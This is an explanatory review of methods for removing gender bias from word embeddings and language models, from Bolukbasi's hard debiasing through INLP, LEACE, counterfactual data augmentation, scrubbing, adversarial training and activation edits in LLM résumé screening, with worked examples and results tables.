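If an embedding places "nurse" closer to "she" than to "he", one remedy is to edit the vector for "nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed this in the 2016 paper that drew attention to the problem. Their method edits vectors that have already been trained, so anyone could apply it to a downloaded file without retraining. It has a hard and a soft version.

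### Hard and soft debiasing

Hard debiasing starts from the gender direction g, a vector of length one estimated from pairs such as she–he. A step called "neutralize" takes each neutral word, subtracts the part of its vector that lies along g, and scales what is left back to length one:

$$w\leftarrow\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{|w-(w\cdot g)\,g|}$$

"Nurse" is then at right angles to g, so its gender projection is zero. It may still be closer to one word in a gender pair than the other, because the two words differ in more than gender. For example, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the difference is larger than for other gender pairs.

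The next step, "equalize", therefore rebuilds the pairs. It gives both words the same content outside the gender direction and places them at equal distances on either side of zero along it. If μ is the average of the two vectors, the subscript g marks the part of a vector along the gender direction, and ν = μ − μ_g, each word becomes

$$w\leftarrow\nu+\sqrt{1-|\nu|^2}\;\frac{w_g-\mu_g}{|w_g-\mu_g|}$$

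Suppose each word vector has three numbers, and the first represents gender. In this invented example, "grandmother" is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), "grandfather" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and "babysit" is (0, 0.6, 0.8), which is already neutral because its first number is 0. "Babysit" has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with "grandmother" and 0.48 with "grandfather". Equalizing changes "grandmother" to (0.70, 0.64, 0.32) and "grandfather" to (−0.70, 0.64, 0.32), so "babysit" has a similarity of 0.64 with both.

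This step also erases real differences in usage. People "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and a language model that uses equalized vectors loses that distinction.

The method also requires a list of words to leave alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gender-specific words out of 26,377, then trained a classifier to extend the list to all 3 million entries in the Google News vectors. The classifier labelled 6,449 entries as gender-specific, and the method treats the rest as neutral. In cross-validation the classifier had an F-score of only about 0.63 out of 1, so the method removes gender from some words that should keep it and misses some neutral words.

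Soft debiasing looks for a compromise. It applies one linear transformation T to every vector, chosen to minimise

$$\big\|(TW)^{\mathsf T}(TW)-W^{\mathsf T}W\big\|_F^2+\lambda\,\big\|(TN)^{\mathsf T}(TB)\big\|_F^2$$

The columns of W are all the word vectors, the columns of N are the vectors for gender-neutral words, and B is the gender direction. The double bars with an F mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The first term penalises changes to the dot product between any two words, and the second penalises any gender component left in the neutral words. A very large λ gives the same result as neutralizing. Bolukbasi and colleagues used λ = 0.2.

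Crowd workers then judged the 150 pairs that most resembled she–he, as they had with the original vectors. The share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19% to 6% with hard debiasing, and by less with soft debiasing. "He is to doctor as she is to …" now gave "physician" instead of "nurse". The vectors stayed about as useful as before. Accuracy on a standard analogy test was 57.0% before and after hard debiasing and 56.8% after soft debiasing, and scores on two word-similarity tests changed by at most 0.4 points.

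The formulas almost guarantee the fall to 6%, which makes it less impressive than it looks. After equalizing, "she" minus "he" lies entirely along g, while the difference between two neutralized words has no component along g. The analogy score for two neutralized words is therefore zero, and the generator can no longer return a pair such as sewing–carpentry. Any stereotyped pair that remains must contain a word the method treats as gendered.

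A fairer test places occupations on the line from "softball" to "football", since neither word is gendered by definition. Before hard debiasing, the five occupations nearest the softball end included "receptionist" and "waitress". Afterward, the five were "pitcher", "infielder", "major leaguer", "bookkeeper" and "investigator". The result is encouraging, but it comes from one line chosen as an illustration.

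### Keeping gender in one coordinate

Some uses of word vectors, such as medical research, need the gender information that hard debiasing deletes. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, trained new vectors that store it in a separate place. Their method, GN-GloVe, splits each vector into a single gender coordinate, w^(g), and all the other coordinates, w^(a). It minimises the usual GloVe error plus 0.8 times each of two further terms:

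$$J_D=-\Big|\sum_{\text{male}}w^{(g)}-\sum_{\text{female}}w^{(g)}\Big|,\qquad J_E=\sum_{\text{neutral}}\big(v_g\cdot w^{(a)}\big)^2$$

The first term separates words that are male by definition from those that are female by definition along the gender coordinate. The second pushes the other coordinates of neutral words towards a right angle with v_g, a gender direction that the program re-estimates on every pass through the data. Users can then keep or drop the gender coordinate.

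In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the average size of an occupation's projection on she–he was 0.080 with ordinary GloVe, 0.052 with GN-GloVe and 0.019 with hard debiasing. GN-GloVe was better at separating definitions from stereotypes. Given four pairs such as waiter–waitress, doctor–nurse, dog–cat and cup–lid, a program had to choose the one most like he–she. It chose the pair gendered by definition 97.7% of the time with GN-GloVe, 84.1% with hard debiasing and 80.2% with ordinary GloVe. Most of the pairs gendered by definition had served as examples in training. On 40 questions built from two pairs not used in training, it chose correctly 75% of the time with GN-GloVe, 25% with hard debiasing and 57.5% with ordinary GloVe. Hard debiasing probably did badly because it had neutralized gendered words missing from its list.

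Zhao and colleagues also put the vectors into a coreference system and tested it on WinoBias sentences that match or go against job stereotypes. The scores are F1 out of 100:

| Vectors | Matching | Against | Gap | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 | 66.5 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 | 66.2 |
| GN-GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 | 66.2 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 | 65.9 |

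Removing the gender direction from the vectors roughly halves the gap, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary text. The rest of the gap may come partly from the system's own training data, where most of the people are men.

### Why the old groups survive

Deleting one direction leaves every other direction in place, and some of those correlate with gender. Take three invented vectors in which the first number is gender:

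| | Before | After deleting the first number and restoring length |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, −0.48) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |
| engineer | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.8, 0.6) |

Deleting the gender direction changes the cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" from 0.54 to 0.28, and the cosine between "nurse" and "engineer" from −0.54 to −0.28. All three words now have a gender projection of zero, but "nurse" is still more similar to "receptionist" than to "engineer", because the second number separates the jobs just as the first one did.

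Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that real vectors behave this way. After removing words that are gendered by definition, they compared hard-debiased and GN-GloVe vectors with their ordinary counterparts. They defined a word's original gender as its projection on he–she in the ordinary vectors.

In one test, a program sorted the 500 most female and 500 most male words into two clusters without gender labels. In another, Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each word's 100 nearest neighbours were originally male, and correlated this count with the word's original gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the original gender of 4,000 others, where random guessing would be 50% accurate.

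| Test | Before hard debiasing | After | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster for their gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Three WEAT tests using first names also stayed significant. With hard debiasing, the p-value was close to zero for career and family words, 0.00016 for maths and arts, and 0.047 for science and arts. Gonen and Goldberg give no effect sizes, so these results don't show how much weaker the associations had become.

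Gonen and Goldberg (2019) conclude that the two debiasing methods they tested mostly hide the bias. In their view, the danger lies in how a program generalises from biased data, rather than in "nurse" being near "she". For example, a program trained on biased hiring records can learn to mark down some stereotypically female words, then mark down others because their vectors are similar.

This result is almost inevitable, because removing the gender direction preserves nearly all similarities between words, and therefore the groups that those similarities form. As in the measure of indirect bias, the removal subtracts the product of two words' gender projections from their cosine and rescales the rest. The average occupation in the Google News vectors has a projection of about 0.08 in absolute value, so the product for two such words is about 0.006 and their cosine hardly changes. Even for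 two strongly gendered words with projections of 0.3, a cosine of 0.50 only falls to 0.45. The scores on the similarity benchmarks barely changed for the same reason.

Some of the gender associations that survive debiasing are not stereotypes. The most female words in the clustering test included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male included "burly" and "training camp". Words about motherhood or sport would form clusters even in a society without stereotypes about jobs, and Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep such links. The tests show that the old gender labels can be recovered, but they do not separate subject matter from prejudice. The figures for professions are more relevant, and they show that hard debiasing weakened the link with neighbours more for professions than for words in general. A hiring program can still use a cluster, whether or not it comes from a stereotype.

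### What defenders of projection can still claim

Ethayarajh and colleagues defended projection on theoretical grounds in the same year. They call a word unbiased for a pair such as man–woman if its entries for "man" and "woman" are equal in the co-occurrence table that the embedding program fits. They prove that projection can produce the same vectors as training on a text in which every word is unbiased in this sense.

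Projection makes the word's vector perpendicular to "woman" minus "man", so it has the same dot product with both words' vectors. If the vectors fit the table perfectly, each word's context vector is a fixed multiple of its word vector. The projected vector therefore also has equal dot products with the context vectors of "woman" and "man", and these dot products are the table's entries.

The theorem requires vectors to fit the table perfectly, which real vectors do not. It also requires deleting every direction spanned by the chosen pairs, without rescaling the vectors first. For hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues instead scaled the vectors to length one and then deleted only the main direction.

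The guarantee also covers only the chosen pairs. A word can be unbiased for man–woman but not for policeman–policewoman, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender. The theorem does not cover whether "nurse" should be near "midwife". Projection therefore removes bias in direct comparisons with the chosen gender words, but it does not remove gender from the vectors altogether.

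The coreference results support this narrower claim, since matching a job to "he" or "she" is close to a direct comparison. A program that learns from labelled examples is a harder case. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained a neural network to predict occupations from the *Bias in Bios* biographies, using several versions of GloVe. The gap is the average difference in true positive rates between women and men, and the last column shows gender leakage from the network's internal representation:

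| Input | Accuracy | Gap | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| GloVe, gender words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Gender direction deleted from all words | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing made the gap wider. Bolukbasi, who had led the 2016 study, and his co-authors attribute this to the removal of noise. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in ordinary vectors their small, irregular gender components obscure the signal from words such as "she" and "Mr". Hard debiasing removes those components but leaves the gendered words unchanged, so the person's gender becomes easier to detect.

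The version in the last row treats "she" and "he" like any other words and merges each gender pair into a single vector. It gave the smallest gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Both parts were necessary, since projection alone widened the gap to 0.103 and merging the pairs alone narrowed it only to 0.080.

Other tasks need some of the information that such a deletion removes. *OSCaR* (2020) warns that aggressive removal also erases valid associations, which a coreference system may need to work out whom a pronoun refers to. It instead makes two wrongly associated concepts, such as gender and occupation, perpendicular to each other without deleting either. The choice of method thus depends on whether the task has any legitimate use for gender.

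### Repeated projection

If several directions contain gender, one can go on deleting them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear classifier to tell male words from female ones, delete the direction it relies on, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat. They call this iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. If the classifier's weights are a, each round does this to every vector x:

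$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{a\cdot x}{|a|^2}\,a$$

In the example with three jobs, the next round would delete the second number, which still separates "engineer" from the other two. Only the third number would be left, so "nurse" and "engineer" would both become (0, 0, 1). This would erase the old grouping and any other information in the second number. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, so each deletion removes a much smaller share of the information.

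Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, each time learning a gender direction from the data and removing it. A linear classifier could separate male from female words perfectly before the first round, but was right only 49.3% of the time after the last. Removing learned directions worked better than removing hand-chosen ones. After ten rounds, a linear classifier was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions chosen by hand from pairs such as she–he.

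Ravfogel and colleagues also repeated several of Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The most gendered words no longer clustered by gender, and the three WEAT results were no longer significant. But a small neural network still recovered the words' original gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the correlation between a profession's gender and that of its neighbours only fell from 0.852 to 0.734. They point out that some of this correlation is harmless. For example, "chemist" still counts as male by this measure if its neighbours are science words that had a male bias before the removal, even if they are now close to it only because they relate to chemistry.

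On the biographies, 300 rounds of INLP cut the gap between women and men from 0.184 to 0.095 with BERT vectors, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) argues that static vectors don't need so many deletions. Deleting only the direction between the average male and average female vectors hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the neighbours of other words less. INLP gave better WEAT scores, though, so its extra deletions had some effect.

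### LEACE and the limits of a linear guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) explains why a single deletion can be enough. Linear classifiers can predict gender no better than a constant guess if, and only if, both genders have the same average vector. Equal averages suffice because, under any of the usual convex penalties for wrong answers, a linear classifier's average penalty on a group is at least its penalty on the group's average vector. If both groups have the same average vector, the classifier can therefore do no better than giving every vector the same answer.

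LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\bar{x})$$

Here x̄ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the direction that correlates with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Unlike INLP, the method does not need repeated rounds of training.

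The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose that on some scale half the women are at −1, the other half are at 1, and all the men are at 0. Both averages are 0, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, but the rule "anyone far from 0 is a woman" classifies everyone correctly. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to calculate the formula.

Removing the gender direction does not ensure equal treatment within an occupation. On BERT vectors of the biographies, LEACE reduced the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the job classifier to the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158. An employer who trains a new model on "gender-free" vectors would face much the same problem.

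He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the problem is general. Suppose 90% of the women in a data set are nurses and 10% are surgeons, and the reverse is true of the men. A linear score gives nurses n points and surgeons s points, regardless of gender. The women average 0.9n + 0.1s and the men 0.1n + 0.9s. These are equal only if n = s, in which case the score doesn't distinguish nurses from surgeons. So once women and men have equal average scores, either the vectors have lost the linear information about the job, or women and men in the same job get different scores.

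For instance, female nurses could score 0.8 and female surgeons 1.8, while male nurses score 0 and male surgeons 1. If 90% of the women are nurses and 90% of the men are surgeons, both groups average 0.9, even though women score 0.8 higher than men in each job. An audit that checks only whether gender is predictable overall would miss this gap.

He and colleagues address this by equalizing the averages within each class, such as nurses or surgeons, instead of across the whole data set. They tested the method on face photographs and chest X-rays, not text. After ordinary LEACE, the sensitive attribute was still detectable within classes in all four models they tested on faces. Ravfogel and colleagues had taken a similar precaution in 2020 by training each round's classifier on the biographies of a single, randomly chosen profession.

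Preventing nonlinear classifiers from detecting gender as well is harder, and the developers of LEACE suspect that no practical method can do it in general without damaging the vectors. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports partial success with the language model Llama 2. Its method edits the model's internal state to make the model prefer words of the opposite gender, and this worked 99.2% of the time. New classifiers could then recover the original gender with 63.3% accuracy, down from 78.1%. With three simpler methods, their accuracy instead rose to between 89% and 99%. However, the better erasure also made the person's profession harder to detect, lowering a classifier's accuracy from 56.2% to 49.5%.

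### Editing a language model while it screens résumés

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited a large language model's activations during a hiring task, in much the same way as researchers edit word vectors. They judged success by whom the model chose to interview, an outcome that Gonen and Goldberg did not test.

In one experiment, language models screened real résumés from information technology with the names and pronouns changed. The models were almost unbiased when given a simple prompt that warned against discrimination. Adding realistic details, such as a description of Meta's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The models favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones. The gender differences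 were generally smaller than the racial ones.

To remove them, Karvonen and Marks calculated a gender direction and a race direction for each layer. Each is the average activation for one group minus the average for the other, scaled by how much each number normally varies. They took these averages from a separate set of artificial prompts, not from the résumés. If u is the direction at length one and v is an activation, the edit is

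$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. Suppose men average 2 along u and women 6. The edit sets every candidate to 4, whatever their original position. Deleting the direction, as hard debiasing does, would set everyone to 0, a value the model may never normally encounter. In early trials such deletion left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, while Gemma 2 and Mistral coped.

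Applying the edit at every layer and to every token reduced the differences to under 2.5 points in all settings and usually to under 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the directions came from prompts that signalled race in other ways. It can therefore reduce the effect of some indirect signs of group membership, which deleting names would miss.

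The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma 3 models. It also changed how many candidates the models accepted. In the realistic setting, the smaller Gemma 3 model accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias. But closing a ten-point gap between two groups of equal size would normally move the average acceptance rate by no more than five points, so the edit probably also made this model more lenient.

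The paper doesn't claim that the edit removed gender from the model, which may still associate nursing with women. The result shows that an edit can be effective for one decision even if a classifier could still detect gender in the activations. The evidence is limited to four open models and prompts that mostly lacked a detailed job description, so the result may not apply to other hiring tasks.

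Research from 2026 suggests that removal may also be incomplete beyond static vectors. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) deleted one gender direction at one layer of a model that describes images. When forced to choose a gender for an ambiguous picture of a nurse, the model still chose female 30% of the time, presumably because other layers and directions also contain information about gender. *GKnow* (2026) switched off neurons related to gender and found that this also made personal pronouns less likely. Switching off only the neurons tied to stereotypes was not enough to change the model's final answers. Stereotypes and ordinary knowledge of gender thus seem to overlap heavily inside these models, as they did in static vectors.

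Gender might also influence a decision through another quality the model represents. Fuentes and Mueller found that steering along an expertise direction changes who gets hired, and that steering along a direction derived from the hiring task itself also changes hiring rates. If gender shifts a candidate's position along such a direction in an early layer, deleting gender in a later layer would not undo that shift. This favours editing every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did, though Fuentes and Mueller found no significant effect of gender on expertise scores in their hiring test.

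An edit to the midpoint doesn't require knowing in advance which gender a model favours. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 percentage points, while ten newer models favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8 points and two showed no gap. Instructing the models to help women would have widened most of these gaps.

Editing activations requires access to the model's internals, but employers who use a commercial chatbot can change only its input. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports a Japanese hiring test in which telling five models to be gender-neutral made no meaningful difference, but removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of the preference for women.

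## Changing the data, the training or the instructions

Deleting the gender direction from a set of word vectors may not last if the system that uses them keeps adjusting them. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested a coreference system that starts from word2vec vectors and updates them as it trains. Hard debiasing before training cut the system's gender bias by only 15%. They concluded that the system had relearned the bias from its training text, and proposed changing the text instead.

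### Swapping gendered words

Their method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds a copy of each training example with the gendered words swapped. If D is the training set, x a text, y the correct answer and c the swap, the program trains on

$$D\cup\{(c(x),\,y):(x,y)\in D\}$$

The changed training data pairs "The doctor ran because he is late" with a copy that uses "she", and in both sentences the pronoun refers to the doctor. "Doctor" now occurs equally often with each pronoun, so the pronoun's gender no longer helps the program work out who the pronoun refers to.

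The correct swap can depend on grammar. "Her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her shift". Lu and colleagues also leave gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person, so "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't become "King Elizabeth".

Researchers measured bias by changing "he" to "she" in simple sentences about occupations and recording how much the system's scores changed. Training on text with gendered words swapped reduced this difference by 66% and 68% in two coreference systems and by 46% in a small language model. The test somewhat favours this method, because its sentence pairs were made with much the same swap as the extra training examples.

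Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, pointed out that the exception for named people leaves many associations unchanged. If an article describes Tom as a powerful executive and then calls him "he", the copy repeats the association instead of balancing it. They therefore swapped first names too, using American birth records to pair 2,500 female names with 2,500 male names that were about as common and as specific to one gender. They also swapped the gendered words in a random half of the documents instead of adding copies, because in duplicated text almost every word occurs an even number of times, which is unlike natural language.

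In vectors trained on newswire, this reduced the WEAT effect size for maths and arts from 1.32 to −0.19, and for science and arts from 1.50 to 0.48. For career and family, it fell only from 1.74 to 1.45. The researchers also repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests for hidden groups. The most gendered words clustered by gender 58% less cleanly than before on newswire and 39% less cleanly on Wikipedia. A classifier still recovered the original gender of Wikipedia words 88.9% of the time.

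Every version depends on a list of word pairs to swap. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a male word although it now covers both sexes. Other words, such as "breastfeed", have no counterpart.

### Balanced text and the models trained on it

Few employers can train a large language model from scratch, so researchers usually test swapping by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new text. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) did this with three models in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*. They also fine-tuned each model on the original, unbalanced text, a control that many earlier studies lack.

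About 72% of the gendered words in the corpus were male, 22 percentage points above an even split. Plain swapping reduced this imbalance to 12 points, and a version in which a language model checks grammar and facts reduced it to 8. A human reviewer approved 40% of the plain method's decisions in a sample of 100 sentences, compared with 77% when the checks were added.

The fine-tuned models improved much less clearly. These are the results for the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, with the checked version of the swap:

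| Test (ideal value) | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on original text | Fine-tuned on balanced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, stereotyped choices (50%) | 64.1% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| RedditBias (0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions on gender (0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| Completions for stereotypically male jobs (0) | 0.290 male | 0.304 male | 0.026 male |
| Completions for stereotypically female jobs (0) | 0.211 female | 0.100 female | 0.245 female |

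The original text improved results on the first three tests more than the balanced text did, so the improvement between the first and last columns can't be credited to balancing. Balancing had a distinct effect only on the last two tests, in which the model completes sentences such as "The nurse is a". Completions for male jobs became almost evenly split between male and female, while those for female jobs stayed female. This is probably because the researchers added female versions of male sentences but not the reverse, so the balanced text had more women in men's jobs but no additional men in women's jobs. In the smallest model, even completions for stereotypically male jobs became mostly female.

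Swapped sentences can also be unlike anything people write, and training on them can make a model less fluent. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) use a larger model to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discard the sentences that are most ambiguous to the smaller model. They report less bias than with plain swapping and no loss of fluency in five small models, including BERT and GPT-2. But they didn't compare their method with fine-tuning on unswapped text, so some of the improvement may have the same cause as in the table above.

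### Scrubbing and the proxies it leaves

Scrubbing changes the text a system reads about each person instead of the text it learns from. A program deletes names, pronouns and titles, and replaces words such as "fireman" with "firefighter". In the *Bias in Bios* experiments, scrubbing narrowed the gaps between women and men but did not close them.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested how well a classifier could identify a candidate's gender from their 24,000 synthetic profiles. It was right in 96.9% to 99.5% of cases with the original biographies, depending on the embedding model, and in 74.5% to 80.2% after scrubbing. An average of fastText vectors gave the lowest figure and OpenAI's larger embedding model the highest. The range is narrow for models that differ so much in age and size, which suggests that most of the remaining clues are in the texts.

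Words that aren't about gender can still indicate it, and such words are called proxies. Suppose half the applicants for a job are women, and ten unrelated words are each 1.2 times as likely to appear in a woman's résumé as in a man's. A résumé that contains all ten is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as likely to be a woman's as a man's, which is a probability of 86%. Deleting any one of the words would only reduce it to 84%. Some proxies, such as a nursing qualification, are also information the employer needs.

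Other proxies are unrelated to the job. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 real, anonymous job-matching profiles, each combined with 40 names, so women and men had identical qualifications. The researchers then removed the names and merged gendered job words, so that "Beraterin" (female consultant) became "Berater". A simple word-counting classifier still identified the gender of the name in 82.5% of ChatGPT's résumés, 87.7% of Gemini's and 67.0% of those from a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters.

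The best clue in all three was "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a skilled worker that Germans often choose to be inclusive. The models used it more for women. For men, Gemini preferred "Profi", and ChatGPT preferred "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau". The scrubbing program had merged these male and female forms into one but left "Fachkraft" separate, so the choice between them was still visible. Adding "Fachkraft" to the merged group would fix this case, but the researchers had to find it first. A simpler precaution is for applicants to leave their name out of the prompt when they ask a chatbot to write a résumé.

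Leininger and colleagues didn't test whether a screening system would use such clues.

### Training against an adversary

If nobody can list the proxies in advance, training can search for them. An adversary is a second model that tries to guess gender from the main model's internal representation, while the main model learns to make the guess fail. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys built one for scoring candidates. An encoder turns the biography and competency ratings into a vector z. One small network predicts the hiring score from z, and the adversary predicts gender from it. The total loss is

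$$L=L_{\text{score}}+\lambda L_{\text{gender}}$$

where each L is a prediction error and λ sets the adversary's weight. Minimising this in the ordinary way would teach the encoder to reveal gender. A gradient reversal layer between z and the adversary prevents that. It passes z on unchanged but multiplies the correction signal by −1 on its way back to the encoder. The adversary therefore learns to guess better, while each encoder weight θ changes by

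$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{score}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{gender}}}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

with η as the step size. Suppose that increasing one weight would raise the scoring error at a rate of 0.3 and the gender error at a rate of 0.5. Without an adversary, training lowers the weight. At λ = 0.4 the bracket is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so training lowers it more slowly. At λ = 1 the bracket is −0.2 and training raises the weight, which makes the scores worse but gender harder to guess.

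The models learned from scores biased against women, as a real employer's records might be. For every version, the researchers also chose settings that made women's and men's predicted scores more alike. The table shows the recall gap between the best men and the best women in the top 100, in percentage points:

| Embedding model | Gender guessed: original | Gender guessed: scrubbed | Gap: original | Gap: original, adversary | Gap: scrubbed | Gap: scrubbed, adversary |
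|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 98.5% | 74.5% | 57 | 33 | 19 | 17 |
| GloVe | 97.6% | 75.7% | 63 | 19 | 21 | 17 |
| BERT | 99.0% | 77.4% | 53 | 45 | 15 | 23 |
| RoBERTa | 96.9% | 76.8% | 55 | 21 | 13 | 25 |
| MPNet | 99.3% | 77.0% | 55 | 25 | 15 | 13 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 97.7% | 75.4% | 49 | 27 | 13 | 23 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 98.4% | 74.9% | 53 | 31 | 21 | 13 |
| OpenAI large | 99.5% | 80.2% | 49 | 39 | 15 | 11 |
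| OpenAI small | 99.2% | 76.6% | 53 | 35 | 9 | 25 |
| Average | 98.5% | 76.5% | 54 | 31 | 16 | 19 |

(For BERT with an adversary on the original text, the paper prints a gap of 49 points, but its figures for men and women differ by 45.)

On the original biographies, the adversary narrowed the gap for every embedding. With GloVe, the plain model found 48 of the 49 best men and 18 of the 51 best women, while the model with the adversary found 42 and 34. But scrubbing alone left a smaller gap than the adversary alone in eight of nine cases. On scrubbed biographies, the adversary narrowed the gap for five embeddings and widened it for the other four. A difference of five people changes these gaps by about ten points, and each result comes from one test set, so the ranking of individual embeddings means little. Scrubbing outperformed the adversary too consistently to dismiss, at least on synthetic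 biographies, where the words to remove are known.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys don't report how well a newly trained classifier could predict gender after adversarial training. A smaller gap could mean that the encoder removed information about gender, or only that one particular adversary couldn't detect it.

Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, checked for remaining bias by repeating Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test. A program sorted the most gendered words into male and female groups with 99.4% accuracy before treatment, 88.9% after projection and 66% after adversarial training, where 50% would be chance. The vectors covered only 1,312 words from a single book, *Metamorphosis*. Kenna also didn't check whether the vectors were still useful, which matters because scrambling them would also have lowered the accuracy.

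### Further training for job matching

Companies often fine-tune an embedding model on job data to improve its matches, without considering gender. *Unified Work Embeddings* trained a model on 3.3 million pairs of job titles and skills, drawn partly from real vacancies and partly from text generated by GPT-4o mini. Training moved each title closer to the skills it requires. The effect size for associating men with careers and women with family hardly changed, from 0.388 to 0.392, but the effect size for associating men with engineering titles and women with arts titles rose from 1.16 to 1.57.

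The increase may overstate the change, because effect sizes also rise when scores vary less within each gender. Still, learning what engineers do clearly didn't remove the model's stereotype that engineers are men. The training didn't discourage the stereotype, since the model can match engineers with the right skills while still associating "engineer" with men.

The method of fine-tuning may matter too. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, compared two ways of adapting E5, a general embedding model: training it to tell relevant pairs of documents from irrelevant ones, and distillation, which trains it to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Yadav measured the average cosine similarity between women's and men's biographies within each of 28 professions and counted a lower value as more bias. The average was 0.776 in the original model, 0.764 after training on relevance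 and 0.599 after distillation. Only the fall after distillation was statistically significant.

This measure is seriously flawed because, if distillation spreads all biographies further apart, the cosine falls between two women as well as between a woman and a man. When Yadav adjusted for the overall shape of the vector space, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. The better evidence comes from StereoSet, where the distilled model placed stereotyped statements about professions 0.013 closer to their context than unstereotyped ones, compared with 0.002 for the original model.

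On StereoSet's gender questions, though, the model trained on relevance had a slightly larger bias (0.0142) than the distilled one (0.0132), and only the distilled model's bias was statistically significant. This gives little support for treating relevance training as safe. It is also unclear where distillation would have picked up additional bias, because the teacher was the same E5 model used as the baseline. Yadav suggests that copying a teacher's full output preserves and concentrates faint demographic patterns, but the audit doesn't test this, nor does it measure rankings.

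### Instructions compared with other remedies

An instruction is the easiest remedy to try with models that take prompts, since it needs no training data and an employer can change it in a minute.

Instructions have had mostly disappointing results in hiring studies. Asking for neutrality did little in the November 2026 PNAS experiment. It also did little in Hoffstedde and colleagues' test, where removing names worked much better. Karvonen and Marks included a warning against discrimination in their simple prompts, but it was not enough once they added realistic details.

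Developers also have no reliable way to adjust the strength of an instruction. With an adversary, they can try several values of λ and measure the effect of each. The PNAS instruction to favour women overcorrected, and no one knows which wording would have cancelled the penalty exactly.

### What the remedies cost in accuracy

For most of these remedies the measured cost is small, and in some cases performance improved:

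| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping, first coreference system | F1 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| Swapping, second coreference system | F1 | 69.1 | 69.0 |
| Swapping, small language model | perplexity (lower is better) | 83.4 | 84.0 |
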